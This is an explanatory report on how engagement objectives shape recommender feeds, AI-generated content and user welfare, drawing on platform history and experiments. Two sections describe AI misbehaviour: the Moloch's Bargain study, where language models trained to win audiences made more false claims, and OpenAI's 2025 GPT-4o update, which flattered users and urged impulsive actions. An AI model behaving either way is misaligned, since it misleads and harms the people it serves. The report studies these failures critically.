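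Meta used a similar method earlier for the text of ads. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model on past tests in which advertisers had changed only an ad's wording. In a ten-week trial with 34,849 US advertisers, the model raised click-through by 6.7%, from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%, compared with a model trained to imitate good ads. Advertisers could edit or reject every suggestion. The model learned from a single round of past data, but Jiang and colleagues suggest feeding the results of its own ads back into training. They report clicks and the number of ads created, but not whether the new wording was less accurate.

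Learning from real clicks is slow, since a group of 12 TikTok videos needs at least 12,000 showings. A simulated user could remove that delay. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*, trained a model on engagement logs from a short-video platform to predict whether someone would like, share or dislike an item. They then used its predictions to train a second model that selects items. If a company attached such a simulator to a video generator, the company could test thousands of versions of a video before a real person saw one, but the generator's reward would be only a prediction of engagement.

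### False claims in messages trained to win an audience

A model trained to please an audience may also start making things up. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested for this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The title is their name for competitive success that sacrifices safe behaviour.

The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. They had instructions to write persuasively but stay faithful to the source. Another language model played an audience of 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two messages and chose one.

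El and Zou trained the models in two ways. In the first, they kept the message that most of the audience preferred and trained the model to write more like it. In the second, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the characters had thought of both messages. A third language model, GPT-4o, then checked the output for harms. The table gives the share of messages it flagged before and after training with text feedback:

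| Harm | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Populism in campaign statements | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Unsafe encouragement in posts | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

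The best-known figures from the experiment, a 7.5% increase in engagement and a 188.6% increase in disinformation, both describe Qwen's social media posts. The 7.5% means that simulated users chose the trained model's post 57.5% of the time, when an even contest would give 50%. The 188.6% is the rise in the disinformation rate from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Llama's posts also became more popular, winning 52.4% of the time, but its disinformation rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

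Small rates still matter when an agent writes a lot. At Qwen's rates, the number of flagged posts per 100,000 would rise from 1,660 to 4,790, although more than 95% of posts would still pass the check. Some of the other headline figures need care because they combine different runs. The 4.9% gain in vote share matches a result for Llama, while the accompanying increases in disinformation and populism match Qwen's.

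"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning here. The checking model checked only whether a message contained numbers or other quantitative claims missing from the source. This would catch one of El and Zou's examples, in which a trained model turned a death toll of at least 78 into 80. It would miss a false statement without a number, and it would flag a true figure that the trained model had added from memory. People who reviewed 100 of the verdicts mostly agreed with them but found that the check for unsafe encouragement had missed four cases out of ten.

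El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence. Populism and misrepresentation in sales rose again for both models under both training methods, though several of the increases in misrepresentation were smaller than the variation between repeated checks. But disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. Disinformation in posts rose by 77.4% for Qwen with text feedback but fell in the other three comparisons.

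El and Zou also found that the gain in appeal carried over from the simulated audience to real people. Participants chose between sales pitches that Llama had written before and after training, and they preferred the later version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%). El and Zou did not test whether training on real people's choices would produce more false claims. They suggest that it might produce fewer, because real users have outside knowledge and can punish claims they know are wrong.

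The experiment shows that an instruction to stay factual can fail once training rewards popularity. It doesn't show that more engagement generally brings more falsehood. A company that lets an agent write or film content would have to measure false claims in its own system, including claims that don't involve numbers.

### A consumer feed of AI-made video

In September 2025, OpenAI launched Sora, a social app built around generated video. Associated Press' *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) described it as an attempt to capture the attention, and possibly the advertising money, that short videos attract elsewhere. Users typed a prompt, and the model made a video they could share in a feed like TikTok's. Kuaishou's system instead uses predictions about the viewer to determine what the video will contain.

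Downloads of the app fell from about 3.3 million in November to 1.1 million by February, according to *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Social App After Six Months*. Users had also got round the rules against videos of public figures who had not agreed to appear. OpenAI announced the closure in March 2026, and the product became unavailable on 26 April, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025).

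Accounts differ on why OpenAI closed Sora. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive got "addicted" to TikTok while studying it for Sora and deleted it after a three-hour session. The headline says that OpenAI closed Sora for the same reason, but the article's summary attributes the closure to the computing power the app used. That fits The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*, which describes the closure as part of wider cuts to side projects that needed a lot of server capacity. The closure is therefore poor evidence that a feed of AI-made video is bad for its users, or that OpenAI decided it was.

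### How human creators respond

People still decided what to make on Sora, as they do on most video platforms, and creators adapt to whatever a feed promotes. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models this response mathematically. In the model, creators can put effort into quality, which users value, or into tricks such as clickbait, which users dislike. Both raise engagement, but tricks do so with less effort. A user will watch a video only if it is at least as appealing as doing something else.

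A simple version shows what can go wrong. Suppose that:

value to the user = 1 + quality − tricks

engagement = quality + tricks

Tricks take the creator no effort, and the user leaves if the video's value drops below zero. A creator whose video has a quality of 2 can add up to 3 units of tricks without losing the user. Engagement then rises from 2 to 5, while the value of the video falls from 3 to 0. If the feed ranks by engagement, competing creators will all add tricks up to this limit, and users will gain nothing from watching. If the feed picks at random, creators have no reason to invest in either quality or tricks, and every video is worth 1, so users are better off than with engagement ranking.

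The example also shows why good videos can contain more clickbait than poor ones. Higher quality lets a creator add more tricks before the user leaves. Immorlica and colleagues prove that quality and tricks increase together in their model, and find the same pattern in data from Twitter.

Immorlica and colleagues also find that making tricks harder to use can lower the average quality of what people watch, because creators who use fewer tricks need less quality to make up for them. They infer that a platform might get better content by being more open about its metric, even though openness makes the metric easier to game. X's publication of its ranking weights could test that idea. The researchers also show that ranking by engagement can produce less engagement than ranking by quality once creators have adjusted.

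In the model, users can tell what a video is worth to them before they watch it. Real users often can't, so creators may be able to use so many tricks that users watch videos when, on reflection, they would rather have done something else. A video-making agent told to raise watch time has the same incentive as these creators, and it can try new tricks much faster.

On the video app, a new value formula can therefore change which videos get made as well as which ones people see. An ordinary A/B test could miss much of the change in what gets made, because creators make videos for the whole platform and have little reason to adapt to a formula that applies only to a small test group.

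## What earlier engagement objectives produced

YouTube made watch time the goal of its recommender in 2012, after its previous goal had produced bad results, and has been amending the new goal ever since.

### YouTube: clicks, watch time, satisfaction

In early 2011, the team behind YouTube's search and recommendations put video views above everything else, according to Business Insider. Engineers applied machine learning to the recommender and set it to maximise clicks. Views surged, but people often hopped from one video to the next instead of watching long ones through. YouTube gives the example of a tennis fan looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match. The fan clicks on a promising title and finds someone in a bedroom talking about the match. The next suggestion leads to another fan doing the same, and both clicks count as successes.

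Under a watch-time objective, a misleading title gains little if viewers leave after ten seconds. In a 2012 post to creators, YouTube said it now favoured videos that lengthened the whole viewing session, including whatever people watched next. It took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they had found. Views immediately fell by 20%, while time spent watching rose. Some creators were already trying to game the new measure by shortening their videos so that more viewers would reach the end, or by padding them to collect more minutes, and YouTube advised against both.

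YouTube later conceded that viewers regret some of the time they spend watching. By 2015, tabloid-style videos were appearing on people's home pages, and YouTube began to rank them lower. This change took months to show a gain in watch time. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that YouTube changed its recommender in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction". It measures satisfaction partly through a survey that asks viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. Only time spent on videos rated four or five stars counts as "valued watch time". Few viewers answer the survey, so YouTube trains a model on the responses to predict everyone else's ratings.

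Satisfaction is also an incomplete objective, because someone may be delighted with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. Since 2019, YouTube has therefore demoted "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, using a classifier trained on the judgements of human evaluators. In the US, the time people spent watching recommended borderline videos from channels they didn't subscribe to fell by 70%.

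These figures are good evidence that a new objective can quickly change what a huge audience watches. They don't show that the audience was better off, and YouTube chose which figures to release. The Mozilla Foundation argues that the platform still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being. YouTube's agents use engagement-based scores to screen new rewards, which lends that view some support.

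### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook presented its 2018 objective as a way to improve users' well-being. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said he was changing product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). He expected time on Facebook to fall as a result. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found a second motive in internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site.

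Facebook built the first version of the formula, MSI, in just over a month, according to Metz in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. The company asked more than 69,000 people in five countries what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also ran experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write. The weights therefore partly reflected what kept people posting. Many respondents placed a low value on having their posts reshared, but a reshare without added text still got five times the weight of a like.

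A like was worth 1 point, a reaction emoji 5 and a "significant" comment 30. Any comment with at least five different words or symbols could qualify. Facebook then multiplied the points by 0.5 if the two people were merely members of the same group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers. Leaving those multipliers aside, the video app's two videos might score as follows:

| Interaction | Points each | Bicycle repair lesson | Strangers arguing in car parks |
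|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 300 | 100 |
| Reaction emoji | 5 | 10 | 40 |
| Long comments | 30 | 5 | 30 |
| **Total points** | | **500** | **1,200** |

The lesson gets nearly twice as many interactions but less than half the points. The formula gave as many points for thirty people insulting each other as for thirty people thanking the creator.

The change worked by Facebook's own measures, slowing the fall in comments and mostly raising the number of daily users. The internal documents conflict on time spent. Hagey and Horwitz report a decline, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while a November 2019 note that Metz describes lists time in the feed among the measures that rose.

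Publishers and political parties soon noticed that the formula also rewarded divisive and negative posts. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook in autumn 2018 that divisive posts were going viral while articles on self-care and animals struggled. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new formula. When Facebook surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many felt that their feeds had got worse.

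Some of this evidence is weak. BuzzFeed had lost traffic under the new formula, and the Polish figure is a party's estimate of its own behaviour. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months, but those months followed clashes over Catalan independence, which alone could explain the rise.

Facebook's own tests are more persuasive. One part of the formula promoted posts that the company expected people to share or comment on as they passed down a chain of reshares. In early tests, weakening this part for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. When staff proposed extending it to other subjects, Zuckerberg was open to a test but ruled out a launch that would noticeably lower MSI. The company was judging a repair to a faulty proxy by that same proxy. An agent whose objective was MSI would have made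 the same decision without anyone discussing it.

The weight on the "angry" emoji became the best-known detail of the formula. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, report that Facebook's data scientists found angry reactions "much more frequent" on misinformation and toxic posts. The Cato Institute objects that people used the "love" emoji 25 to 30 times as often, so it did far more to promote posts. The totals support this. At five points each, the 429 million angry reactions in a typical week would yield about 2 billion points, and the 11 billion loves would yield 55 billion. But the points from angry reactions could still do damage if they went mostly to the worst posts.

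Facebook cut the weight on the anger reaction to zero in September 2020. Its data scientists then found that users were getting less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, while their activity on the site stayed the same. Facebook also adjusted other weights and stopped counting single-character comments in the same overhaul, so the change to the anger weight may not account for the whole improvement.

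Merrill and Oremus also report that Facebook tried to limit harmful posts by cutting their scores, often in half. This didn't work for the highest-scoring posts because scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred points, but a few reached a billion, and half of that was still enough to top anyone's feed. A penalty that multiplies a score therefore needs a cap on the score, especially if an agent can keep adding new boosts to the formula.

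Facebook moved away from its meaningful social interactions (MSI) metric in stages. By late September 2018 it was mixing the metric with recommended video in 11 countries, after finding that MSI reduced daily use on Android phones in India. In 2021 it began giving less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

### An audit of Twitter's ranking

Hostile posts may do well because people choose to follow hostile accounts, in which case the ranking formula isn't the main cause. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, designed an audit of Twitter to separate the effect of the ranking formula from the effect of whom people follow.

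In February 2023, 806 US users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about both sets, mixed in random order. The table gives the difference in answers between the ranked and chronological tweets in standard deviations, a unit based on how much answers normally vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a moderate one.

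| Participants' judgement | Ranked compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Twitter users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but for political tweets they preferred the ones they would have seen in date order. Twitter's experiments had found that the ranked feed increased time on the site, so a team that looked only at time would have judged the ranking of political tweets a success too.

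The comparison controls for whom people follow, which makes it good evidence that the ranking itself amplified anger and hostility. It may understate the effect, since years of ranked feeds had already influenced whom people followed and what they wrote. However, the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally, and they judged every tweet in turn, including ones they might normally have scrolled past. Milli and colleagues also re-sorted the tweets by what users said they wanted, which reduced hostility mainly by removing tweets from the other political side.

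X has since changed the formula, so these figures describe the feed of 2023. The outrage finding that Stanford HAI described in August 2026 suggests that the underlying problem persisted after the change.

### A chat assistant that learned to flatter

Direct approval from users can mislead a system too. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its ChatGPT assistant, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, behaviour that AI researchers call sycophancy.

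OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made its model sycophantic. The company trains its models with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the model's behavior much as the weights in a value formula shape a feed. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

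OpenAI's tests before it launched the new version of GPT-4o mostly looked good. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the formal tests measured sycophancy, and the company launched the model on the strength of users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision. In its first public explanation, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted on its community forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025).

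The A/B test could hardly have caught the problem, because thumbs-up ratings were both part of the training reward and one of the test's measures of success. The video app's evaluation would have the same flaw if it used likes both in its agent's objective and to check the outcome.

OpenAI restored the earlier version and added tests for sycophancy. It also committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good. Its diagnosis is plausible but preliminary, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI didn't publish a test that isolates the effect of the ratings.

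### Does ranking change political attitudes?

The Twitter audit and Facebook's tests show that ranking changes what people see. Whether ranking also changes what people believe is more disputed, and the largest experiments found no such effect.

During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds. Besides spending less time on the platforms, these users saw more political content and more from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. Their political attitudes and their level of polarisation didn't detectably change. Two related experiments, one that removed reshared posts and one that reduced posts from like-minded sources, didn't change attitudes either, according to Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social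 media polarizes us overblown?*

These results are strong evidence that switching off ranking would not quickly calm users' politics. They also show that sorting posts by date does not guarantee quality. Untrustworthy content may have increased partly because the date-ordered feed lacked the safeguards of a full ranking system.

The experiments have limits, though. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Facebook made emergency changes to its feed after the election to slow false claims of voter fraud. The comparison group was therefore using an unusually cautious version of Facebook for part of the study. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) counts 63 emergency measures from around early November 2020. Like other tests on a small share of users, the experiments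 also couldn't measure how creators adapt, so they would have missed any damage MSI did by leading parties to attack each other.

A newer experiment suggests another reason for the null result. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 US users to X's ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among the roughly one quarter who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked feed raised engagement and made views on policy and current events more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. For example, 25% of those who switched regarded the criminal investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching from the ranked to the chronological feed had no comparable effect.

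Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed showed users more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations, and users new to it began to follow conservative activists. People who later switch to a chronological feed keep the accounts they found through the ranked one, so the ranking still affects what they see. If that explanation is right, researchers in the 2020 experiments switched off the ranking after much of its effect had already occurred. A platform could avoid this problem by setting up a holdout group before it launches a change.

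Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed respond differently to a ranked one, and the researchers could adjust only for the differences they had measured. The result also doesn't show that the objective of engagement caused the shift, since a platform's owner may have other aims for its feed. Neither switch affected partisanship or affective polarisation (hostility towards the other party).

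Affective polarisation did change in an experiment that targeted hostile posts directly. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024 for *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; a later version appeared in *Science* in 2025). A browser extension sent the users' feeds to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. If a post expressed at least four, the extension moved it far down the feed for one group. A second group saw extra posts of this kind, and each group had its own control group.

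After a week, people who saw fewer of these posts rated the other party 2.1 points warmer on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1). Those who saw more rated it 2.5 points colder (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.8). Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of change in US polarisation. Anger and sadness also moved in the expected directions while people were using the feed, but not in the survey afterwards. An outside researcher told Makin, writing in *Scientific American*, that the effects might fade or build up over time.

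The two X experiments are compatible, because Piccardi and colleagues removed about 91% of one kind of post, while switching between X's own feeds makes smaller changes to the mix of many kinds. Hostile posts can make people colder towards their opponents, at least for a week, and a ranking system can control how many of those posts people see. Nobody has shown that an ordinary engagement-ranked feed as a whole increases this hostility in the long run.

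The 2024 version of the study also found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts when it moved the hostile posts down the feed. With so few participants, it could have missed a drop that a large company would care about. Still, together with the cases of the angry emoji and YouTube's tabloid videos, the result gives some reason to doubt that removing harmful material must greatly reduce engagement.

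### The dispute over radicalisation

Critics long argued that YouTube's recommendations lead people down a "rabbit hole", with each suggestion a little more extreme than the last because that keeps them watching. Later research found less of this than many expected. Milli and colleagues summarise studies in which viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. A 2020 study by Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that people's viewing of far-right videos on YouTube matched broader patterns in what they viewed across the web. Both findings suggest that many viewers of extreme videos were already looking for them.

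The dispute remains open for two reasons. First, YouTube changed its recommender in 2019, so studies of the later system can't settle what the earlier one did. YouTube reported that, after the change, recommendations led people to watch 70% less borderline content from channels they didn't subscribe to, which means the earlier system had produced more than three times as much of this viewing. Second, subscribing to a channel doesn't show that a viewer found it without the recommender. The ranked feed on X changed whom people chose to follow, and YouTube's recommendations may affect subscriptions in the same way. The evidence is against recommendations as the usual route to extremism, but it can't rule them out for a small group of viewers.

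### Ranking and well-being

Critics also blame recommender systems for depression and addiction. These claims can confuse the effects of ranking with the effects of using social media at all. A correlation between heavy use and low mood doesn't establish either effect, because unhappy people may spend more time online. Experiments in which people give up a platform can show that using it caused harm. In one experiment listed by the Partnership on AI, people paid to leave Facebook for four weeks reported slightly better well-being. But they gave up their groups, messages and friends' photos as well as the ranking, so the result doesn't show which of these had made them feel worse.

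Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X isolated the effect of the feed's ranking. Over seven weeks, people who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more engaged, but their well-being did not change significantly.

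## When engagement and user welfare come apart

Suppose a user opens the video app at ten in the evening, planning to watch for fifteen minutes, and watches car-park arguments until half past eleven. She laughs a lot, but the next morning she is tired and wishes she had stopped sooner. The app logs ninety minutes of watch time, but whether this was good for her depends on how we define welfare.

### Four standards of welfare

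The simplest standard for user welfare is what people choose. A user who could have closed the app at any moment and didn't presumably wanted to go on. Economists call this inference revealed preference. The best argument for it is that users know things no designer can know, such as what sort of day they had and what else they might have done with the evening. Choosing also means giving something up, whereas anyone can tell a survey that they love serious films. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) write in *Recommendation and Temptation* that one of them signed up to a DVD rental service, ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* first and returned it unwatched four months later.

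Another standard is what people endorse on reflection. A user might spend ninety minutes on a feed and later decide that she had wanted only fifteen. This standard lets her be the judge but allows that her choices in the moment can be mistaken, so it can account for regret. Its weakness is that people's answers depend on when and how they are asked, and some answers describe the person they would like to be.

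Welfare might instead be how people feel. Feelings matter even to someone who has no opinion about their viewing habits, and researchers can use standard questions to compare feelings across large groups. But a sad news report can be worth watching, and a feed could keep someone mildly content for years while their other interests lapse.

The broadest standard is how people's lives go, including their health, friendships and knowledge, whether or not they notice a change. It can reveal harms that users have got used to. But someone has to decide what belongs in a good life, and few people would want a video company to make that decision.

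Users' considered judgement is a reasonable default for the video app, because it lets them decide what was worth their time. It works less well for children, who may not yet have settled views about how much viewing is good for them. It also works less well for slow harms such as lost sleep, which the company would have to measure separately.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

People can choose things that, on reflection, they would rather not have. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who sees guests empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The host means well, but some of the guests who ate the chips were hoping the bowl would go away.

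Their model gives each user two selves. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item while it is interested, and gives up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, it stays interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, further items are worth nothing to it, but it still gives up W for each one.

The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. With probability p, the item appeals to the impulsive self and the user moves on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. They count only the reflective self's gains and losses as the user's welfare.

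The following example is a simplification of the model, with one probability and one net value for each feed. A session continues after each item with probability p and otherwise ends, so its mean length is 1/(1 − p) items:

| | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of continuing | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Net value per item | +0.2 | −0.05 |
| Mean session length | 2 items | 10 items |
| **Total value to the user** | **+0.4** | **−0.5** |

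If the app switches from Feed A to Feed B, engagement rises fivefold but user welfare turns negative. An agent that measures only session length would record the switch as an improvement.

The simplification leaves out the decision to open the app. In the full model the reflective self makes that decision, and it foresees what the impulsive self will do. If the user does open the app, the averages are:

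welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

engagement = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the items the reflective self wanted and the second covers the extra ones that follow. Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so the user wants five items on average. The agent then makes the feed steadily more moreish:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | Welfare per visit |
|---|---|---|
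| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

At a p of 0.9, a visit would last 14 items and leave the user 4 points worse off, so the user stops coming. Engagement peaks just before the user stops coming, at a p of about 0.83, where sessions average ten items and welfare is zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the feed with the most engagement gives the user zero welfare.

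A platform that wanted only to help its users could make the same mistake. It can observe session length but not welfare, and better videos lengthen sessions too. If sessions grow from five items to nine in an A/B test, the platform can't tell whether better videos caused the increase. Every step looks like progress until the user quits the platform. In a real app, users would reach their limits at different points, so they would probably leave a few at a time, and longer sessions among those who remained could hide the loss for a while.

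A gripping video is often a better one, so removing everything moreish isn't the answer. If value in the example rose with moreishness, so that v = 2 + 0.8p, welfare would peak at 6 when p = 0.5. Welfare and engagement would rise together up to that point, after which engagement would keep rising while welfare fell.

Engagement can also be a misleading measure of user welfare when nobody is tempted. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if the most engaging feed is not the best one for the user, either it tempts the user more strongly to keep scrolling or it holds their interest for longer while giving less value per item. For example, a creator who splits a ten-minute bicycle repair lesson into twelve parts wastes the time of people who need every part by keeping them watching for longer.

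Conversely, engagement is a fair proxy when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. If p never exceeds α, and value per item always lies within β of some typical value v₀, then maximising engagement costs the user at most:

2βT + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

T is the session length that is best for the user. With α and β both at 0.05, v₀ at 2 and T at 5, the loss can't exceed about 0.6, which is small compared with a possible welfare of about 5. With α at 0.8, the limit is 8.7, which is too high to offer any protection. A library of repair lessons might meet the conditions, but an open video app almost certainly doesn't.

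### Temptation and the alternatives to the app

Kleinberg and colleagues' model explains how long people stay. Anwar and colleagues model which item they pick, and they include whatever the user might do off the platform. Each option has an enrichment value, which is what the user really wants from it, and a temptation value, which is its immediate pull. The user picks the option with the highest choice score:

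choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

A λ below 0.5 means that temptation counts for more than enrichment. Suppose λ is 0.25 and the user's alternative is scrolling through another app:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle repair lesson | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Two friends race to rebuild a bicycle | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Strangers arguing in car parks | 2 | 8 | 6.5 |
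| Scrolling through another app | 1 | 5 | 4.0 |

If the app recommends only the lesson, the user scrolls elsewhere and gets an enrichment of 1. If it recommends only the race, the user watches it and gets 6. If it recommends both the race and the arguments, the user picks the arguments and gets 2. Adding a recommendation can therefore leave the user worse off, which could not happen if people always chose what was best for them.

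The right recommendation also depends on what the user would otherwise be doing. Revising for an exam, for example, has an enrichment of 10 and a temptation of 1, so its choice score is only 3.25. Any of the three videos would pull the user away from revising, which is better for them, so the app would do best to recommend nothing.

Anwar and colleagues prove that the best policy is to recommend, at each step, the item i with the highest value of:

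P(user picks i) × enrichment of i + P(user doesn't) × average enrichment of the alternatives

The proof assumes that the platform knows everything about its users and videos except which alternative is available at any given moment. In practice, it would have to estimate enrichment and temptation by comparing users' ratings with their choices, assuming that people give enrichment more weight when they rate than when they choose. It would also have to ask users how worthwhile their other activities are.

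The evidence so far comes from simulations. With 1,000 artificial users and 250 items, the policy beat recommenders based on clicks, ratings, temptation or enrichment alone. It also beat them in a test using real film ratings from the MovieLens website, but Anwar and colleagues had to simulate the clicks, and they treated their model's estimates as the truth about the users. The tests show that the method works if people behave as the model assumes, but they can't show whether people actually behave that way.

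In one set of simulations, where the alternatives to the platform were worse than its own items, recommending by clicks did more good than recommending the most enriching items, because it kept people away from those alternatives. So a company that replaces watch time with a measure of how enriching items are could leave its users worse off.

### Losses without temptation

Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, find a large gap between engagement and welfare even when users have perfect self-control. In their model, the platform shows two items at a time, and the user picks the better one or neither. Popular items suit everybody fairly well. Niche items put most people off, but a small fraction f of users love them. Before some random variation, a niche item is worth (1 − f)/f to a fan and −1 to anyone else, so its average value across users is zero.

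When f is small enough, the platform gets the most engagement by showing popular items forever. Engagement counts whether a user picks an item, regardless of how much they like it, so delighting a few fans adds almost nothing.

The alternative policy begins with one popular item and one niche item. It keeps the niche item for users who go on choosing it and drops it for everyone else. The outcome depends on the discount factor δ, which is the weight the platform gives to each choice relative to the one before:

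| Change from the most engaging policy | δ = 0 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | −10.6% | −1.2% | −0.12% |
| User welfare | +29.3% | +51.1% | +53.4% |

Offering a niche item to someone who dislikes it reduces engagement at that moment by 10.6%. When fans are rare, though, the first refusal is enough to end the trial. A platform with a discount factor δ of 0.99 in effect gives weight to the next hundred or so choices, and the loss nearly disappears when spread over that many. A very patient platform using this policy recovers almost all the welfare it could have provided if it had known each user's taste from the start.

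This result is much more optimistic than Kleinberg and colleagues', but it rests on strong assumptions: users always pick what is best for them, there are only two types of item, fans are rare, and the platform is patient. The two items also appear side by side, so a user who dislikes one can take the other, whereas an app that plays one video at a time risks losing the user with each experiment. The main analysis also assumes that the platform knows how tastes are distributed, although Besbes and colleagues found a similar pattern in numerical tests without that knowledge when strong niche tastes were uncommon enough.

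The 53% rise in average welfare is also unevenly shared. If 1% of users are fans, each niche item is worth 99 to them, compared with 1 for a popular item. These fans account for the whole gain, and everyone else, including the typical user, loses slightly during the trial.

The two models suggest that improving the feed would reduce watch time by different amounts. If the video app has simply never shown repair lessons to the people who would love them, it can start showing them and lose very little watch time. If its users stay because the videos are moreish, raising welfare means losing more. In the earlier example, cutting p from 0.8 to 0.5 raises welfare from 1 to 4 but shortens sessions by a third.

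### How much viewing people would rather avoid

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) estimated how much social media use comes from poor self-control. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads and recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on Android phones.

In one experiment, a randomly chosen group could set daily time limits on their own apps. The limits took effect the next day, and most of the group could not immediately override them. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78% set ones that constrained their use and kept them into the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, the group used the six apps studied for 22 minutes a day less than the control group, or 16% less. Participants would give up an average of $4.20 to have the limits for three weeks. This is a difficulty for strict defenders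 of revealed preference, because willingness to pay for limits is also a revealed preference.

In a separate randomisation, Allcott and colleagues offered some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. These participants used the apps for 56 fewer minutes a day, a drop of 39%. Their daily use was still 19 minutes lower in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. Using the apps less now makes it easier to use them less later, which means that overuse leads to further overuse.

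Allcott and colleagues put both results into an economic model and estimate that without self-control problems, people would use the apps 48 minutes (31%) less per day. That estimate depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how demand responds to price, whereas the 22 minutes was measured directly. The participants were volunteers in the first months of the pandemic, and the surveys guided them through setting their limits. People offered the same tool without guidance would probably have cut back less.

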